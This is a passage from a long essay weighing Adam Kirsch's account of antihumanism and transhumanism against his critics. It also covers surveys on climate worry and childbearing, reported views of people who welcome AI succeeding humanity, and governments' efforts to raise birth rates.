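The account fits transhumanists badly. Rubin calls it "a stretch" and notes that Kurzweil promises immortality, a choice of virtual worlds and unheard-of sexual pleasure, none of which sounds like a sacrifice. In *Trans Antihumanism*, David Randall (2023) of the National Association of Scholars, a conservative American group, similarly traces antihumanism to despair and disgust, but transhumanism to a mixture of fear and delight. He thinks people are more likely to abandon their bodies because the alternative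 is more fun than because they hate humanity, so he considers transhumanism the greater long-run challenge.

Kirsch's comparison with religion also separates the two camps. In a passage quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *It's the End of the World as They Know It*, he says that many religions expect the end of humanity to transform us physically and spiritually, whereas extinction would just make us vanish. Kurzweil is plainly on the religious side, because he expects to be changed and to enjoy it.

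Kirsch could reply that the species would still be giving itself up, even if individuals benefited. This reply applies better to people who want separate machines to take over than to people who want to become machines. Shapiro (2026) reports in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, believes we have a moral duty to produce a superior species and then step aside. This demand for sacrifice resembles Knight's much more than it resembles Kurzweil's sales pitch.

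### Seventy million people

Kirsch also expects the two camps to find some common ground in politics. He told the Templeton Foundation that one could easily imagine both preferring a world of 70 million people to one of 7 billion. Seventy million people, roughly the population of France, would be enough to do everything humans need to do and would burden the planet much less. Cooper thinks many transhumanists would welcome this, because they like the idea of a small, scientifically educated population working towards a high-tech utopia. If every woman had one child, the population would take six to seven generations, or about 200 years, to fall to that level.

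The population of 70 million is Kirsch's own illustration, and in the interview he doesn't name anyone who has proposed it. The two camps would also want it for different reasons, and probably not for long. Transhumanists who hope to fill the universe with thought eventually want an enormous number of minds, even if few of them have bodies. Knight would not want to stop at 70 million. Anyone satisfied with that number isn't asking for humanity to disappear.

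### Ćirković's case against the symmetry

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who is sympathetic to transhumanism, makes the most sustained attack on the parallel. In an essay accepted by the *Journal of Posthuman Studies* in March 2026, he calls Kirsch's "symmetry hypothesis" misguided.

He begins with evolution, in which new forms of life don't have to wipe out old ones. Microbes that need oxygen did not eliminate those that can't tolerate it, and birds flourished alongside mammals. So the arrival of posthumans or intelligent machines need not mean the end of ordinary humans. Kirsch claims that no organic creature could be durable enough for interstellar travel, which would at least leave us behind on Earth. Ćirković complains that Kirsch gives no argument for this and ignores a large technical literature.

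Ćirković then argues that even if nobody with a human body remained, human values could survive in whatever came next. He says most actual transhumanists don't regard the extinction of ordinary humans as necessary, unavoidable or desirable. Extinction also prevents all further choices, while a transhumanist future leaves many open. He concludes that humanism and transhumanism are much closer to each other than either is to antihumanism.

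The argument from evolution shows that replacement isn't inevitable, but not that it's unlikely. Mammals and birds have mostly coexisted, but humans, who are mammals, have exterminated many bird species. Kirsch could also say that microbes that can't tolerate oxygen now live mainly in places like mud and animal guts. His opening claim is about the end of humanity's *reign*, which would be over even if people survived on a reservation run by machines. This reply defends his opening claim, but not his talk of a world from which we have disappeared.

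Whether human values would survive depends on what replaces us. Kirsch imagines machines to which our greatest spiritual achievements would seem as crude as a coyote's howl, and it is hard to see how such machines could carry on our culture. Ćirković is right that extinction closes off every choice, but if machines took over completely, they would make any choices that remained.

Ćirković's triangle depends heavily on his definition of transhumanism, which covers any thought or action that assumes the human condition isn't fixed and can be rationally improved. This would make Rachel Carson and everyone who supports vaccination transhumanists, so it naturally places transhumanism close to humanism. Kirsch uses the term more narrowly, for the creation of intelligent life that is no longer Homo sapiens. Even so, Ćirković's conclusion seems right about people who mainly want longer and healthier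 lives. The New York Review of Books supports him, noting that some of transhumanism's roots lie in liberal humanism and that the wish to transcend the human condition is itself very human.

Kirsch's parallel works best for people who want separate machines to inherit the Earth. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, warns against treating them as a special case. Torres argues that many influential people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by separate machines still expect posthumans to supplant our biological species, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. This is probably the best defence of Kirsch, because it isn't clear what would happen to people who declined to be transformed. But it shows a danger in what these people want, not that they welcome our disappearance, as Kirsch's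 parallel requires.

A few people in AI do openly welcome the replacement of humans. Samuel (2026), in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, describes a symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025 on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. When the former congressman Brad Carson said there that AI should be a tool, Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that Richard Sutton, a far more prominent figure and a pioneer of training machines by reward, had earlier called succession to AI inevitable and said we should not resist it. Elon Musk is more ambiguous. In 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humans were not just a "biological boot loader," the small program that starts up a larger one. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would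 be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader," as quoted by Torres (2026) in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, but Musk did not say that humans should disappear. Tech Policy Press recounts that the investor Peter Thiel, asked in June 2025 whether the human race should survive, hesitated and then said yes. Letting a benevolent AI govern people is a different idea. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes talking to an AI developer who expected this and whose greatest fear was everyone dying. Shapiro, who once believed in replacement, describes its supporters as a "growing, but still small" chorus.

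## What does Kirsch conclude, and is the idea spreading as he expected?

Kirsch does not want the future he describes. In WhoWhatWhy's podcast interview *Would the World Be Better Off Without Us?* (2023), he hopes that people will find ways to produce energy without polluting, and he says he would not want to be a transhumanist. But his views have changed "slightly in the direction of resignation." He has come to think that objections from people like him have never stopped progress and never will, so we should think about what is going to happen rather than what we would prefer.

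He gave the Templeton Foundation a historical reason for this. People don't give up a technology because they dislike where it is heading, he said, and civilization keeps advancing towards "places we don't want to go." This is fairly plausible for technology, because each step usually benefits somebody, but much less so for antihumanism. Nobody gets richer or healthier by agreeing that the species should end, and Kirsch expects moral arguments for extinction to fail. His resignation about intelligent machines may be justified, but he has little reason to extend it to Knight or MacCormack.

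Objections sometimes work even against technology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. As Kirsch recounts in The American Scholar, scientists around the world condemned this, and he went to prison for three years. Kirsch still expects gene editing to become standard prenatal care. That may happen, but in this case people saw where a technology was heading and stopped it, at least for a while.

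### Kass and the wisdom of repugnance

In the book's last chapter, "The Sphere of Spiritual Warfare," Kirsch considers how humanists might resist. One possible ally is Leon Kass, a molecular biologist who became a leading conservative bioethicist and opposed human cloning. Kass argued that repugnance sometimes expresses a deep wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He gave the example of incest, which horrifies us for reasons that go well beyond the genetic risks of inbreeding. He thought a similar horror at cloning showed that cloning violates something we rightly hold dear.

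Kirsch replies that most people once felt the same horror at homosexuality and at marriage between races. People overcame those prejudices by examining them. Kirsch thinks Kass wants to avoid such examination, so that "reason falls silent when it most needs to be heard." He also asks why a clone could not live as dignified a life as an identical twin, who is also a genetic duplicate. Repugnance also fades. Many people found "test tube babies" sinister in 1978, when the first was born, but some eight million people have since been conceived that way.

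Charles Rubin answers in The New Atlantis that Kirsch has misread Kass, who never claimed that all repugnance was wise. Kass treated it as a reason to reflect, and he wrote at length about the ethics of cloning. The correction is fair, but Kass also said that reason could not fully articulate the wisdom in repugnance, which lets him appeal to it even when he runs out of reasons. The examples of past prejudice show that repugnance can't settle a question, but they don't rule it out as a reason to examine one.

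Rubin's version of repugnance gives mixed results when applied to extinction. Most people recoil from MacCormack's sadness that no plague has wiped out humanity, and when they ask themselves why, they find an excellent reason, which is that plagues kill people who want to live. They may also recoil from Knight's proposal, but he doesn't want anyone to die early, so they would need a different argument, which the feeling alone doesn't provide.

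### Can humanists set limits?

Kirsch thinks humanists face a further problem because transhumanists appeal to the same principles humanists honour, such as freedom, reason and moral autonomy. To stop transhumanists, humanists would have to draw a line and forbid people to cross it. Kirsch calls this arbitrary and "the classic posture of the reactionary." Cooper considers this a sharp observation.

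Rubin thinks it begs the question, because Kirsch assumes that people who want humanity to end stand for freedom and reason. A plan to end humanity quickly enough to save the environment, for example, would probably leave people very little autonomy. Gilbert Meilaender, a Christian ethicist writing in Commonweal, doubts that limits to progress are always arbitrary.

A limit is arbitrary only if there is no good reason for it. Humanists accept laws against dumping mercury in rivers, although these restrict factory owners' freedom, because mercury poisons other people. For the same reason, they could support a ban on building a machine that might kill everyone. They don't need to forbid Knight's volunteers from choosing not to have children, since other people will go on having them. They can respect that choice and still think the argument for universal childlessness is wrong. So the conflict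 Kirsch describes is real for some enhancements that harm nobody else, but it hardly arises for extinction.

Kirsch then takes an idea from two Catholic critics of liberalism, Patrick Deneen and Adrian Vermeule: believers who give up some power and freedom don't experience this as a loss, because it expresses their belief in something more important than themselves. He finds the same spirit of sacrifice in the revolt against humanity, and admires its ethical ambition. Rubin calls this a missed opportunity, because self-limitation could also lead people to use technology more cautiously and look after the Earth while continuing to live on it.

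This is the best of Rubin's objections, and it can be extended. Kirsch doubts that people can restrain their appetites, but if everyone could agree to have no more children, they could surely agree to eat less beef and leave more forest alone. The ecological case for voluntary extinction therefore requires far more restraint than would be needed to make extinction unnecessary. This objection does not apply to Benatar's argument, which is based on suffering.

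### The book's ending

As Kidd describes the final pages, Kirsch thinks most people are too attached to "the species status quo" to accept the drastic self-limitation these thinkers demand. He concludes that the revolt "casts doubt on the goodness of the human species and its whole history." He allows that humanists need not be happy about a posthuman future. In his last sentence, he hopes we won't have the "bad luck" to belong to the final generation, which will watch humanity in its present form vanish.

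Reviewers disagree about what Kirsch concludes. Ćirković thinks Kirsch is defending a third way, which he calls "mere humanism," and thinks it would be unstable. He asks whether it would mean banning advanced AI research or re-educating people who want civilization to collapse. Rubin thinks Kirsch has surrendered and effectively joined in advocating extinction, while hoping that some later generation will have to live through it. Randall thinks Kirsch would like people to oppose both movements but doesn't believe they can do so effectively.

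Randall's reading fits the interviews best. Ćirković's questions would be good for someone with a programme, but Kirsch doesn't offer one. Rubin goes too far, because expecting something is different from advocating it. Kirsch's last sentence also calls it bad luck to see humanity disappear, which no convinced antihumanist would say. But Rubin is right that Kirsch gives his readers very little to resist with.

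Cooper and Kidd find something more positive in the book, a case for Kingsnorth's kind of modest withdrawal, which Kidd calls quietism. Cooper notes that the book contains no call to arms and suspects that Kirsch shares Kingsnorth's longing for a gentle retreat from the ugly world people have made. Both philosophers have a professional interest in the subject. Cooper has since published a book about pessimism and nature as a refuge, and Kidd was writing one on misanthropy. Their reading rests mostly on Kirsch's approving discussion of Kingsnorth, which comes well before the end, so quietism seems to describe Kirsch's mood better than his conclusion. Quietism is also hard to reconcile with the claim that humans are essentially destroyers, because somebody who lives modestly and tends a few acres isn't destroying much.

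### What the replies achieve

Kirsch finds it hard to argue with people who say that humanity will someday disappear, since science and many religions agree with them. But Rubin convincingly replies that this doesn't make it good to end humanity. Every individual will die too, and we don't think this justifies suicide or murder.

Rubin also argues that making extinction a goal would make present work pointless. Kirsch concedes that if we knew the species would vanish in fifty years, "all the projects that give our lives meaning would become absurd." Rubin thinks they would be even more absurd if we were trying to bring about that end. Following Kant, he says that people can work for a future they won't see because their descendants will benefit. He asks why anyone would build institutions or maintain bridges without descendants.

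Some work would lose its point, since nobody would start a forty-year programme to cure a disease if the last patients would be dead by the time it finished. But a nurse who relieves somebody's pain this afternoon has done something worthwhile whatever happens in fifty years, and a volunteer who replants a forest for the orangutans expects them to benefit from it for centuries. The argument shows that deliberate extinction would be very bad for the last generations, which Benatar already acknowledges, but it doesn't show that this harm outweighs all the human and animal suffering that extinction would prevent.

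Meilaender starts from birth, because transhumanists want to make it unnecessary and antihumanists want to stop it. He replies that bodily human life is good because God has honoured it, above all by taking a human body in Jesus. Christians expect life on Earth to end one day, but they hope for a new and different life, and meanwhile they take what the writer Madeleine L'Engle called "the risk of birth."

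For someone who doesn't share his faith, most of this only states the opposite value. Benatar thinks being born is a harm and Meilaender thinks life is a gift, and neither view would give the other man a reason to change his mind. But Meilaender's use of L'Engle's poem contains an argument that doesn't depend on faith. She begins by calling the present, with its wars and hatred, the wrong time to have a baby, and then recalls that Jesus was born under Roman occupation, when the time was no better. Parents have often had children in frightening times, and many of those children were glad to be alive, so a bad forecast isn't enough to show that nobody should be born.

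Randall asks humanists for "arguments of delight." He thinks that if human life is worth having, they should be able to say what makes it enjoyable, and he offers an example adapted from Andrew Marvell's joke about the grave: "The net's a fine, beguiling place, but none I think do there embrace." Friendship and embraces count as evidence against Benatar's claim that most lives are much worse than people realize. They don't answer Knight, who never denied that people enjoy themselves and who objects to some of what they enjoy, such as flying to a beach.

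Randall also predicts that antihumanism will die out, because despair and disgust are too exhausting to keep up for more than a generation or two. He may be right about despair, but Knight has campaigned since 1991 and still makes jokes, so the wish for extinction doesn't seem to require despair.

### Four different beliefs

Kirsch wrote in The Atlantic that the revolt had already spread beyond the fringes of the intellectual world and could transform politics and society in the coming decades. The New York Review of Books points out that he doesn't claim it has reached the centre of the culture. In the WhoWhatWhy interview, however, he says that these ideas "don't stay on the fringe." As evidence, he says that many young people expect a much worse future and wonder whether it is right to have children. He expects politics and culture to change as these young people take over institutions.

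This evidence runs together several beliefs that somebody can hold separately:

- The future will be bad.
- I want fewer children, or none.
- Human extinction is likely.
- Human extinction would be good.

Only the last is antihumanism in Kirsch's sense. A woman might decide against having a baby because she expects terrible heatwaves and doesn't want a child to suffer through them. She would hold the first two, probably because she cares what happens to people.

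The most often cited survey on this subject dates from 2021. Caroline Hickman and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 online, 1,000 in each of ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil and the United States. *Hope and Fear*, a study of Californian adolescents, reports that 59% of Hickman's respondents were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% found the future frightening, 39% were hesitant to have children because of climate change, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed."

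These numbers strongly support Kirsch on the first belief and give him some support on the second and third, though "doomed" could mean either extinct or heading for misery. They don't support him on the fourth. *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action*, a paper on population and climate policy, adds that 83% thought people had failed to take care of the planet. This implies that people could have taken care of it, so it isn't quite misanthropy, though it sounds close. Distress was also greater among those who thought their governments were responding badly and felt betrayed by them. People who feel betrayed when governments don't protect their future presumably want a future.

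Newer research mostly concerns the second belief. *From conception to care* (2025), a review of 59 studies, reports that people who worry more about the climate tend to want fewer children, especially in Europe. Only one of the studies on having children came from Africa, where birth rates are highest. Not every study finds this link. *The Impact of Climate Change Awareness on Fertility Intentions in Palestinian Society* (2025) cites a Swedish study of 98 people in which awareness of climate change made no difference to plans for having children. *The impacts of climate change on women's reproductive and sexual health*, a review published in May 2026, includes an American study of 792 women in which those with and without children were about equally concerned. However, their average age was about 49, so many of them had decided whether to have children before climate change was much discussed.

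The reasons people give matter more here than the size of the effect. Some people see childlessness as a way to reduce their ecological footprint, which is close to Knight's advice. But *The nexus between environmental concern and future childbearing aspirations among university students* (2025), a study from Bangladesh, also describes research on young, educated Chinese people who worried about the long-term welfare of the children they might have. It also reports that in Poland climate worries made people less inclined to have children, but fear of death made them more inclined. *The role of climate change anxiety in shaping childrearing intentions* (Aran, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a study of 441 childless people in British Columbia, also treats the issue as one of worry about an uncertain future.

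Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, came much closer to testing the fourth belief. They questioned 2,507 people, including members of the British and American public and British students, and found that people think human extinction needs to be prevented. They also asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to everybody. These participants did not regard extinction as uniquely bad, apparently because they were thinking about the people who would die and not the generations who would never live.

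Antihumanists might take a little comfort from this, but when the researchers replaced the killing with mass sterilization, more people thought that losing the whole species was uniquely bad. The sterilization scenario is the closest to Knight's, except that his volunteers choose it. The result suggests that a peaceful extinction makes people notice what would be lost. The study predates Kirsch's book, so it can't show whether opinion has changed since. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) return to the subject in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, and rightly treat how likely extinction is and how bad it would be as separate questions.

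In the Washington Free Beacon, Oliver Wiseman doubts that "let's all die" has much appeal as a slogan, but he thinks antihumanism should be taken seriously because some millennials are forgoing children over the climate. The Christian magazine Comment says the idea has spread into environmental discourse and the boardrooms of technology companies. Its main evidence is Peter Thiel's hesitation over whether the human race should survive, but Thiel is not a radical environmentalist.

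Even a rare belief can have serious consequences. In May 2025 a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal prosecutors said his motive was a belief that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that it is best not to exist.

### Governments want more babies

Kirsch was right that birth rates would become a political issue. He told WhoWhatWhy that it was easy to imagine scientists agreeing that people should have few or no children, and religious people and others who distrust scientific authority reacting furiously. He expected such questions to become central to politics in future generations.

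So far, governments have mostly encouraged people to have more children. China limited most couples to one child until 2015, but it has allowed three since 2021 and in 2025 began paying parents an annual subsidy for each young child. Kirsch told the Templeton Foundation that governments are trying hard to raise birth rates, usually without success. They worry about shrinking workforces and how to fund pensions. Some poorer countries with fast-growing populations still encourage smaller families, but they do this to make their people better off, not to make room for other species.

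Kirsch suggests that antihumanists could welcome the fall in birth rates and even try to speed it up. But the fall is not evidence that anyone agrees with them. South Korean women had an average of only 0.72 children in 2023, and the usual explanations are expensive housing, long working hours and the cost of educating a child. A couple in Seoul who stop at one child because they can't afford a bigger flat are doing what Knight would advise, but they may never have considered whether humanity should continue.
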